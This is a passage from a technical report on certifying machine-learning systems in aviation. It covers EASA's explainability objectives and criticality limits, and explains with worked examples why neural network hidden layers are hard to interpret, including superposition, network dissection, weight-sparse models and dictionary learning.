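The agency admits that the W-shaped process may not make the inner design of a complex model transparent enough. It therefore adds objectives for explainability, which it defines as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The objectives differ by audience. Engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators want to see in detail how the system works inside, while pilots and controllers want explanations they can use during operations.

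Nine objectives serve the technical audience. The last column below applies them to the runway network and is illustrative.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Runway network |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List everyone other than end users who needs explainability at any stage of the life cycle, with their roles, responsibilities and expected expertise | Training engineers, reviewers at the authority, accident investigators |
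| EXP-02 | Characterise the explainability each group needs to support development and learning assurance | Reviewers need to know whether the network relies on something other than the runway |
| EXP-03 | Identify and document methods, at the level of the item and/or its outputs, that satisfy those needs | Maps of the pixels that influenced each corner |
| EXP-04 | Design the system to indicate confidence in the output, based on measurements or quantified uncertainty | An estimated pixel error for each corner |
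| EXP-05 | Design it to monitor that inputs stay within the ODD, in range and distribution | A flag for images taken from too far away or in fog |
| EXP-06 | Design it to monitor that outputs stay within specified performance boundaries | A flag for four corners that cannot form a runway |
| EXP-07 | Design it to monitor that outputs stay within the specified level of confidence | A flag when the estimated error exceeds two pixels |
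| EXP-08 | Ensure that the results of this monitoring are among the recorded data | Stored flags |
| EXP-09 | Provide means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after operations, the system's behaviour and its interactions with the end user | Stored images and corner positions |

A developer could meet EXP-04 to EXP-09 without looking at a hidden layer. The demand for insight into the model comes from EXP-02 and EXP-03. According to the anticipated means of compliance for EXP-02, explanations should at least help strengthen the link between input and output, detect bias remaining in the model, and support the "absence of unintended behaviours". In conventional software, tracing code to requirements serves the last goal.

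EXP-03 is loose because it allows methods that explain the item "and/or" its outputs. Item-level methods describe the network in general. One of EASA's examples is finding the inputs that most strongly activate some part of the network. Output-level methods explain a single answer, for instance with a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affected it. A developer could arguably comply by documenting only saliency maps. A reviewer might then notice that the network had used a compression artefact in the sky, but only by examining an image where this happened. EASA calls its list of methods illustrative and expects it to change with research.

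EXP-03 applies again when a developer moves an approved network to a different airport or to a new version of the training framework. If only the onboard computer changes, the monitoring and recording objectives apply again, but EXP-03 does not.

Data recorded for accident investigation should let investigators reconstruct the order of the system's inputs and outputs and identify any unexpected behaviour that helps explain the accident. Issue 2 does not call for recording activations. Because the weights stay fixed, investigators could recompute the activations from stored images, but they would still have to work out what the values meant.

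### Explanations for people who use the system

Whether a system needs to provide explanations during operation depends on how much authority it has. EASA defines three levels, which are separate from the assurance levels A to E. At Level 1 the system assists a person who decides, at Level 2 the person and system work as a team, and Level 3 is advanced automation. A Level 1A system, such as a display that highlights nearby traffic, only improves what a person perceives and has no explanation requirements beyond the existing rules for cockpit design. Explanations during operation become necessary from Level 1B, where the system helps a person choose between options. EASA expects developers and authorities to need explanations at every level.

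Ten objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, cover operation. The applicant first identifies which outputs need explaining. Explanations must be clear, unambiguous and relevant enough for the user to judge whether a decision is appropriate. The applicant also sets their timing and level of detail, and lets users ask for more. A novice may want more detail than an experienced pilot, and in an emergency there is only time for a short explanation. A system that can lower the landing gear by itself, for example, should inform the crew beforehand, because the gear changes how the aircraft performs. Training must prepare users for warnings from the monitors, and users must receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act.

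EXP-17 requires the applicant to "ensure the validity of the specified explanation". A clear, relevant and well-timed explanation can still be wrong about what the network computed, and such an explanation may do more harm than none. EASA supplies anticipated means of compliance for most of its objectives on explanation quality, but not for this one.

HF-01, another objective for people who work with the system, asks the applicant to design it with "the ability to build its own individual situation representation". The objective is meant for Level 2B, where person and system pursue a common goal and can redistribute tasks as they go, as a pilot and a virtual co-pilot might. The word "representation" also appears in research on hidden layers. EASA explains "situation representation" as the machine equivalent of situation awareness and says it chose the term to avoid personifying AI. It means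 collecting and processing information about the environment, the system and the user, with the aim of "enabling extrapolation of a target status in the near future".

To comply, the applicant must give the system access to relevant parameters over a sufficient period and enough computing power to process them. The objective and its guidance do not mention hidden layers or activations. Conventional code that keeps a table of the aircraft's state and projects it forward might satisfy HF-01, and a network might fail to satisfy it even if its activations were perfectly readable. HF-01 would not apply to the runway network alone, because that network does not collaborate with anyone, although Valentin and colleagues invoke the objective for their own network.

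### Limits on criticality

Regulators also compensate for missing traceability links by keeping networks away from the most dangerous functions. EASA says it set its initial limits because there is little operating experience with the new guidance and because there are not yet acceptable ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at high criticality.

The industry committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing a standard for the same purpose, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Draft 7, presented in August 2025, covers only supervised models that stop learning before they enter service. The table compares the most critical level each document allows. Ground systems for air traffic use two other scales, the software assurance level (SWAL) and the assurance level (AL), on which lower numbers are stricter.

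| Document | Aircraft | Ground, SWAL | Ground, AL |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA Issue 2, supervised learning | C | 3 | 4 |
| EASA Issue 2, unsupervised learning | D | 4 | 5 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 draft 7, supervised learning | C | 2 | 3 |

EASA and the draft industry standard set the same limit on supervised learning for aircraft, but the draft allows it at one more level for ground systems. The developer of an air traffic tool at SWAL 2 could therefore follow the standard completely and still fall outside what EASA says it will initially accept.

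The standard, ED-324, is late. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and planned to publish in June 2026. Outsiders could comment until mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). In October 2026 the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Documents with use cases and supporting information are due in June 2027.

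EASA is meanwhile turning Issue 2 into regulation, under terms of reference set out in its *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it says contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. A second proposal, which will apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation, was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March but had not yet been answered, and that the second proposal had not been published.

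The first proposal keeps the cautious approach, with an initial cap on criticality and no learning during operation. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone-industry blog 120magl, lists systems whose failure could be catastrophic among the exclusions. If the proposal sets no stricter limit, it could allow functions at level B, which Issue 2 excludes. However, the blog is a secondary source and gives the exclusion in a single line.

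In June, EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), symbolic AI (reasoning over explicit knowledge) and Level 3 systems. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), an unsigned essay, reports that EASA now describes the operational domain and the ODD together as a "proxy" for traceability. A reviewer who can't trace an answer to a requirement can still check whether the network was working in the conditions its developer declared. This would catch a network used in fog without being trained for it, but not one that relies on the wrong cue in clear weather.

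### Rules outside aviation

The guidance for road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, is less prescriptive. Slides by Critical Systems Labs, a consultancy, quote its statement that nobody can give detailed process or product requirements that would make an AI system's remaining risk acceptably low. It sets out principles that each project uses to build its own safety argument. A carmaker could include evidence about hidden layers in that argument, but the quoted passages do not call for it.

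The EU's AI Act has articles on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy for high-risk systems (120magl). The transparency article concerns whether users can interpret a system's output, and a developer can make that possible without explaining the intermediate representations. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use, although no authority has to certify the model first.

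### Whether certification needs explanation

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, wants more than EASA asks for. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes its view that "black box" systems, meaning those whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track, are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. The association calls interpretability and traceability essential throughout a system's life, and it wants AI to meet the same standards as any other system. Its position rests on an argument that Vidot and colleagues made more cautiously, that if nobody can link the parts to requirements, something else has to show what the parts do.

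The industry committee responds differently to the same loss of traceability. SAE International & EUROCAE describe their draft as "performance-based" and call safety in machine learning "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". System-level requirements determine the required performance, data quality and development process. Once deployed, a model is treated as software that is either correct and qualified or neither.

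In *Runway Sign Classifier*, a 2023 paper hosted by NASA, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues show how such a case can work in practice. Their system uses neural networks to detect and classify airport signs from an aircraft. They had already shown how a version with one network could meet level D. To reach level C, they use two redundant networks of dissimilar design and careful data management. They do not explain what either network's hidden layers represent.

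The benefit of a second network depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each misreads one sign in 100. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same sign only once in 10,000 cases, and the system could withhold an answer whenever they disagreed. But a dirty or half-hidden sign is hard for both. If the second network also misreads a fifth of the signs that the first misreads, both fail once in 500 cases, twenty times as often. Developers can measure this overlap on test images. To predict it for other images, they would need to examine the networks' internals to learn whether both rely on the same cues.

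Conventional aviation practice can allow redundant items to be developed to a lower assurance level than the function they share. In Issue 2, EASA rules this out for items within a learned component. According to mefby, the proposed Issue 3 would allow a reduction of one level where a system demonstrably makes operations safer overall.

EASA's position is between the two, though in practice closer to the committee's. It wants learning assurance to open the black box "as much as practicable" and provides for safety measures where this fails. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that developers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by refining requirements. It then suggests questions for authorities to put to applicants about the data, performance, robustness and the human role. None of the questions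 concerns what a model computes internally.

The committee has a reasonable case for functions at level C, because the tolerated failure rate is low but can still be measured by testing. By the same rule of three, showing a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which is 34 years on one simulator or about four months on a hundred. EASA does not give this as a reason for its limit. The result would also depend on how closely the simulations resembled real flights, since a network that relied on a quirk of the simulated images would pass the test but could fail in flight.

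At level B the tolerated rate is a hundred times lower, and the same hundred simulators would have to run for 34 years. Developers who want to use networks at this level will need another kind of evidence, whether or not they accept the ECA's view of black boxes.

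## Why hidden layers are hard to read

An engineer can print every weight and activation of the runway network and still not know what the values mean. This is because each layer works on the previous layer's output, the network may spread one property of the image over many units, and a layer may encode more properties than it has units.

### Layers built on layers

Many networks use a rectifier, or ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit is then either off, with an output of 0, or on, passing its sum along unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a single linear function, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A linear region is a connected set of inputs over which this function stays the same. Inside one region, an engineer could replace the network with a table of coefficients. At the border, some unit switches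 and a different table applies.

A small example shows how layers multiply these regions. Let a layer with two units receive a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and pass on

$$t(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$$

A layer of two ReLU units can turn an input $x$ between 0 and 1 into an output that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0.5 to 1. This folds the interval in half, so 0.25 and 0.75 both become 0.5. If a second layer repeats the fold, four inputs (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) become 0.5. Ten such layers contain 20 units and divide the interval into 1,024 linear pieces, while a single layer of 20 units can produce at most 21. An engineer who sees the value 0.5 after the tenth layer knows only that the input was one of 1,024 numbers, and needs the activations of earlier layers to tell which.

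Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use this picture of folding to derive general bounds. A network with $N$ rectifier units has at most $2^N$ regions, because each unit is either on or off. They also prove that with suitable weights, a network with $n_0$ inputs and $L$ layers of $n$ units (where $n \ge n_0$) has at least this many:

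$$\left\lfloor \frac{n}{n_0} \right\rfloor^{(L-1)\,n_0} \sum_{j=0}^{n_0} \binom{n}{j}$$

However, suitable weights may be very unusual. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) studies how many regions networks have in practice. The table gives the figures for a network with two inputs and three layers of 32 units.

| Quantity | Regions |
|---|---|
| Upper limit, 2⁹⁶ | about 8 × 10²⁸ |
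| Number that suitable weights can reach | at least 34,668,544 |
| Most that one layer of 96 units can have | 4,657 |
| Hanin and Rolnick's prediction for random weights, 96²/2 | 4,608 |

Hanin and Rolnick then trained this network to memorise random points with random labels, a task on which extra regions should help. The number of regions rose, but never beyond a small multiple of its initial value. To create many regions, a unit has to switch on and off repeatedly as the input changes. That takes very large or finely coordinated weights, which random initialisation is unlikely to produce and training seems unlikely to produce either. Their theorem assumes that slopes and biases stay within limits. Training doesn't guarantee this, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental.

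These results weaken the idea that depth makes networks extremely intricate, but mainly for networks with few inputs. The average number of regions grows roughly as the number of units, $N$, raised to the power of the number of inputs. When the inputs outnumber the units, Hanin and Rolnick's bound is no better than $2^N$. A runway image, for example, has 150,528 input values. Depth is not what makes the limit so high in such cases, though. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2017) found that a deep network can have more regions than every single-layer network of the same size only if its units outnumber its inputs.

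The runway network has no linear regions in the strict sense, because attention multiplies activations by one another. It is still hard to read because each layer builds on the one before. The weights of a unit in layer six describe how it combines the outputs of layer five, so a reader can't interpret the unit from its weights without knowing what those outputs represent.

### Properties spread over many units

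An engineer could still work through a network layer by layer if each unit stood for one thing people have a name for. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) measured how often this happens in convolutional networks. They assembled images in which people had labelled objects, parts, materials, textures and other concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, and compared units with 1,197 of these.

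For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of image positions, and marked the areas where it rose above that level. They then compared these areas with the labels. The score of unit $k$ for concept $c$ is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

where $M_k$ is the area the unit marks in an image, $L_c$ is the area labelled with the concept, and the sums run over the images. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04.

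This standard is lenient. If a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the concept covers 1,500, and they share 100, the score is 100/2,400, or about 0.042. The unit counts as a detector even though 900 of the 1,000 pixels it marks lie outside the concept. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

Human raters also checked descriptions of units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained to recognise places. They agreed with earlier human descriptions for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer and 57 of the 96 in the first. They accepted the automatic labels for 71 per cent of these units in the last layer but only 37 per cent in the first.

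Bau and colleagues tested whether any direction in a layer's activation space looks as meaningful as a single unit. They randomly rotated the 256 axes of the last convolutional layer, so that each new axis mixed all the old units, and scored the layer again. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations reduced it by less.

The rotation does not affect what the network can do. If $f$ is the network up to this layer, $g$ the rest and $Q$ the rotation, the next stage can simply undo it:

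$$g\big(Q^{T} Q f(x)\big) = g(f(x))$$

Single units in this network carry more meaning than random mixtures of units, so they are worth examining. But no test of the outputs could distinguish the readable version from the rotated one. A developer could also lose readable units without noticing. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations to speed up training, accuracy was 50.5 per cent instead of 50.0, but the number of detectors dropped significantly. They suspect that the technique lets training rotate the axes.

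Whether the axes should mean anything depends on the architecture. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that a function such as the rectifier acts on each unit separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to line properties up with units. No such function acts on the lists of numbers that a transformer carries from layer to layer. In principle, an engineer could rotate them, adjust the weights that read and write them, and have a model that behaves identically. The 384 numbers for each patch in the runway network are of this kind, which helps explain why most of them represent no property by themselves, although a direction through all 384 may.

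### More features than units

Some units respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a unit that responds to two types of animal faces and also to car bodies, an example that helped popularise the idea.

It is hard to measure how common such units are. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) identifies the most active 30 per cent of neurons in GPT-2, a language model, for each of the two classes in a dataset of film reviews, and finds that the two sets overlap by more than 60 per cent. Two random sets would overlap by about 30 per cent. But both classes are film reviews, so a neuron that responds only to talk about films would appear in both sets. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that a neuron can also seem to mix concepts because the inputs share a word with several senses.

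A leading explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, demonstrated it in a model small enough to analyse completely. Its input is a list $x$ of $n$ features. Each feature is 0 with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high $S$ makes the features sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. A matrix $W$ squeezes the $n$ features into $m$ hidden units, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and the same matrix, transposed, tries to recover them:

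$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stands for feature $i$ in the hidden layer. For a single feature, the formula becomes

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\, x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term comes from the feature itself. The sum is interference from other features, which is zero only if their directions are at right angles to $W_i$. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

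$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

Without the rectifier, both positive and negative interference add to the error. The best such a model can do is give each of the $m$ most important features its own direction and drop the others. With the rectifier, negative interference adds no error as long as only one feature is present, because the rectifier turns a negative reading for an absent feature into 0, the correct value. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference.

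Elhage and colleagues trained models with five features and two hidden units. When every feature was always present, the model represented only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the model represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. At that level, two or more features occur together in only about 8 per cent of inputs, so errors on combinations add little to the loss.

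### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is simple enough to calculate by hand. Give the features A to E directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart. The product of two neighbouring directions is cos 72° = 0.309, and that of two directions 144 degrees apart is cos 144° = −0.809. Set every bias to −0.309, which just cancels the interference from one neighbour. The model then recovers these values when each feature present has size 1:

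| Features present | A (0°) | B (72°) | C (144°) | D (216°) | E (288°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only A is present, its output is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691, which is too low but still shows that A is present, and the other outputs are correctly 0. When the neighbours A and B are both present, each adds 0.309 to the other's output, which cancels the bias, so both outputs are correct. When A and C are both present, the outputs are badly wrong. A and C each come to 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the rectifier turns into 0, while B, which is absent, gets 0.309 from each of them, loses 0.309 to the bias and ends up with an output of 0.309. When all five features are present, their directions cancel out, and the hidden layer is the same as when none are present.

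If a layer instead used its two units for A and B and treated the other three features as 0, its average squared error would be 0.6 when a single feature is present, against about 0.1 for the pentagon. With all five present, its error would be 3, against 5 for the pentagon. Training therefore favours the pentagon when features are sparse, meaning that they rarely occur together.

The example is slightly idealised, since trained models lengthen their vectors to offset the bias. This doesn't remove the fault, because if the vectors and the bias grow until a single feature reads 1, the false reading for B rises to 0.447.

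### Rare combinations of conditions

Suppose A is haze, B is snow on the runway and C is low sun. On a hazy approach into low sun, later layers would receive a weak signal for snow and none for haze or low sun. A tester who tried each condition separately would miss this error, because the network would detect each one correctly.

Ordinary data would probably not reveal the fault. If haze and low sun occur independently, each in one per cent of images, a training set of 12,000 contains about 120 images of each and roughly one with both. One image barely affects the loss, and a separate test set may have none. A monitor that checks for images outside the operational design domain might also miss the fault, because the domain permits both conditions. A developer could test combinations deliberately, but 30 conditions make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

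Training also tends to put faults where there is the least data. Elhage and colleagues found that features which often occur together end up at right angles or, if there isn't room, side by side, like A and B in the table. Features that never occur together tend to point in opposite directions. So the combinations most likely to cancel out are those that are missing from the training data but possible in service.

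A network may not give a single rare condition its own direction. In the pentagon experiments, when one feature occurred about 2.5 times less often than the others, its vector shrank to zero and the other four formed two opposite pairs. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports a similar pattern in larger toy models, where more frequent features tend to have longer vectors and most vectors have a length near 0 or 1. Because the loss weights features by importance, developers may partly remedy this by giving images of rare conditions more weight or collecting more of them.

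The pentagon exaggerates how much two features would interfere with each other in a real layer. In a space of 384 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.05 in magnitude, so one feature hardly disturbs another. About a hundred other features would have to be active at once to produce interference about half as strong as a feature itself. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over from their toy models to real networks.

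### Polysemantic units by accident

Polysemantic units can also arise without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues on models with at least as many units as features, where every feature could have its own direction. Training starts from random weights, which may happen to favour the same unit for two features. Noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activations, can then keep both features on that unit. Lecomte and colleagues proved this for simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

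Finding a unit that responds to both haze and worn paint doesn't show that the layer has too few units for its features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a researcher who claims superposition has to show that the feature directions are not at right angles and that the features can be recovered from the activations. The researcher could establish the stronger claim that the layer represents more features than it has units by recovering that many features.

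The cause of the mixing matters to a developer who wants a more readable network. If the layer has too few units for its features, adding units should help, or researchers can try to separate the overlapping features afterwards by dictionary learning. If the mixing is an accident of the starting weights, extra units may not remove it, and changing how training begins might work better. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, many more concept detectors appeared, which suggests that the original layer had too few units. With 1,024 or 2,048 units, the number of distinct concepts did not rise much further. By then the network may have had a detector for every concept useful to its task, or something other than width may have kept the rest mixed.

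### Same outputs, different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw pictures of a skull that look identical. Each network takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing parents from 15 candidates, usually without a fixed target. The researchers trained the other, which has the same architecture, from random weights in the conventional way to reproduce the skull.

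Every hidden unit has a value at each pixel, so the researchers could also draw each unit as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and different units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the patterns are irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. The researchers also varied one weight at a time. Some weights in the bred network changed the height of the mouth or closed one eye, while those in the trained network only distorted the skull.

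Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured because the network computes one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces. They also call it entangled because pieces that should be independent affect one another.

Kumar and colleagues think it unlikely that the trained network is orderly along some other set of axes, as the rotation experiment might suggest, because its units contain fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. They also looked for better axes with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and varied the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of axes. The trained network still looked disordered, while the bred one kept changing in meaningful ways. However, principal components are always at right angles to each other, so principal component analysis could miss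 features in superposition.

The comparison covers a handful of small networks, each of which draws one picture, and nobody knows how far it applies to larger ones. Kumar and colleagues offer GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a hint that it does apply. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time, as if it had separate mechanisms for adding different things. They accept that such errors fade in larger models but argue that the cause may remain, so the hypothesis is difficult to test from outputs alone.

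If the hypothesis holds for the runway network, the network might locate runway edges by one mechanism in daylight and another at dusk. A reviewer who found a readable daylight mechanism and checked it would learn nothing about the other, and might not suspect it existed.

### Networks trained to be readable

None of this means that hidden layers have to be opaque. Human raters could make sense of most units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and Elhage and colleagues mention clear curve detectors in the early layers of another image network. Developers can also train networks to be readable from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with small language models that complete Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

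Researchers in one study forced most of a model's weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, until about one in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. Each unit then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many units.

To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and connections) that could still do the task with every other unit frozen at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. When they disabled only the units in a circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

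The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single marks. An attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines the answer. A reviewer could comment on each connection almost as they would on a line of the landing-gear code.

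Reading a circuit also let Gao and colleagues predict a failure. One model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the complete model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is perhaps the paper's most encouraging result for certification, because the researchers inferred the fault from the mechanism and then built the test that exposed it.

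However, if the total number of parameters is fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve both, but Gao and colleagues could not yet keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. Their sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as equally capable dense models. If an onboard computer took a tenth of a second to process an image with a dense network, it would take 10 to 100 seconds with an equally capable sparse one. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think sparse models of this type are unlikely to ever match the efficiency of dense ones.

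The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the task uses nine of them. An unintended function could involve any of the other 32. Only some units keep the same meaning across all the training data, and in circuits for harder tasks, concepts are still spread over units that also have other functions. The researchers interpreted just three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

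For existing networks, Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type. The effect was weaker on a second task, and they describe this work as preliminary.

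A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), examined single weights in OpenAI's coding model, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and an ordinary dense language model as a control. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained individually, and that the same is not true of dense models. This is a step towards the level of detail needed for traceability, but an explained weight still lacks a requirement, like the untagged line about 250 knots in the landing-gear code.

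## Features found by dictionary learning: can they serve as components?

Weight-sparse models have to be trained as sparse from the start, and they run slowly. For networks that already exist, such as the runway network, researchers look for readable parts after training. Their main method is dictionary learning, which rewrites a layer's activations as sums of a few learned directions, called atoms. If one atom stood for "painted threshold bars", an engineer could list it in a certification file and link it to a requirement, as developers of conventional software do with a function.

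The landing-gear code shows the standard such an entry must meet. Anyone who opens the file, today or next year, will find the variable `low_count`. The file contains the whole program, and if an engineer changes how `low_count` works, the warning changes. An atom would need four properties to match this. It must be identifiable, meaning that the activations determine it and rule out rival sets of atoms. It must be stable, so that repeating the analysis or retraining the network yields it again. The atoms together must be complete enough to account for nearly all of the layer's activity. Each atom must also be tied to behaviour, so that changing it changes the output in the way its name implies.

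### How dictionary learning works

Let $z$ be a list of activations, such as the 384 numbers that the runway network holds for one patch. The method looks for a matrix $D$, whose $m$ columns are the atoms, and a list of coefficients $x$ such that

$$z \approx Dx, \qquad \text{with at most } k \text{ entries of } x \text{ different from zero}$$

Every atom has length 1. Because of superposition, there are usually more atoms than units, and $k$ is small.

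Take a made-up layer with two units and three atoms:

| Atom | Direction | Supposed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $d_1$ | (1, 0) | Threshold bars |
| $d_2$ | (0, 1) | Approach lights |
| $d_3$ | (0.6, 0.8) | Runway edges |

The activations (3, 4) equal $5d_3$. They also equal $3d_1 + 4d_2$, but that takes two atoms, so the sparser reading is that the image shows runway edges. The activations (5, 4) equal both $5d_1 + 4d_2$ and $2d_1 + 5d_3$. Each sum uses two atoms, so neither reading is sparser, and one engineer would read bars and lights while another would read bars and edges.

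Finding the sparsest $x$ is so hard for large dictionaries that all practical methods approximate it. Matching pursuit picks the atom with the largest dot product with $z$, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what remains. For (5, 4) the dot products are 5, 4 and 6.2, so it picks $d_3$ with coefficient 6.2, which leaves (1.28, −0.96). It then picks $d_1$ with coefficient 1.28 and stops, with (0, −0.96) unexplained. It misses both exact answers, though the squared error is only about 2 per cent of the squared length of $z$.

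K-SVD, an algorithm from 2006, learns the atoms by alternating two steps. It first keeps $D$ fixed and finds sparse coefficients for every sample, for instance by matching pursuit. It then updates the atoms one at a time. For each atom, it takes the samples that use it, subtracts the other atoms' contributions, and sets the atom to the direction that best fits the residuals. If two samples use $d_3$ and their residuals are (3, 4) and (4, 3), the atom moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.71, 0.71), the direction halfway between the two residuals.

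A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small network that does both jobs by ordinary training. Its encoder computes the coefficients in a single step, and its decoder rebuilds the activations:

$$x = \sigma(Wz + b), \qquad \hat z = Dx + c, \qquad L = \|z - \hat z\|^2 + \lambda \|x\|_1$$

The first part of the loss $L$ penalises poor reconstruction. The second part penalises the sum of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. In the example, this penalty would favour bars and edges, whose coefficients add up to 7, over bars and lights, whose coefficients add up to 9. It would do so even if the network went on to use bars and lights. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients.

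SAEs became the standard because they scale. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) closed much of the gap in scale with a version of K-SVD that works in batches. It processed 2.6 million activation vectors from a language model in about eight minutes; the team estimates that the original K-SVD would have needed more than 30 days. (Valentin later applied K-SVD to the landing network.) The batched version and SAEs scored about equally on standard tests, except that SAEs did better on one measure of readability. The team suggests that both may be close to the best possible scores. That is plausible, but the two methods could score similarly without finding the same atoms.

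### Whether the activations determine the atoms

Without the limit on $k$, the problem has no single answer. For any invertible matrix $A$,

$$Dx = (DA^{-1})(Ax)$$

so one good dictionary yields infinitely many others that fit just as well. Locatello and colleagues proved a more general result in 2019. From unlabelled data alone, no method can be relied on to recover the separate factors behind the data unless its built-in assumptions match the way the data arose. As Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) note in *Archetypal SAE*, the theorem makes no assumption about the kind of data, so it covers SAEs trained on activations too.

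Sparsity is one such assumption. If only a few features are present at a time, it can single out the right dictionary, provided the atoms aren't too similar. The coherence $\mu$ of a dictionary is the largest dot product, ignoring sign, between any two of its atoms. Even when $D$ is known, theory guarantees a unique and recoverable $x$ only if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

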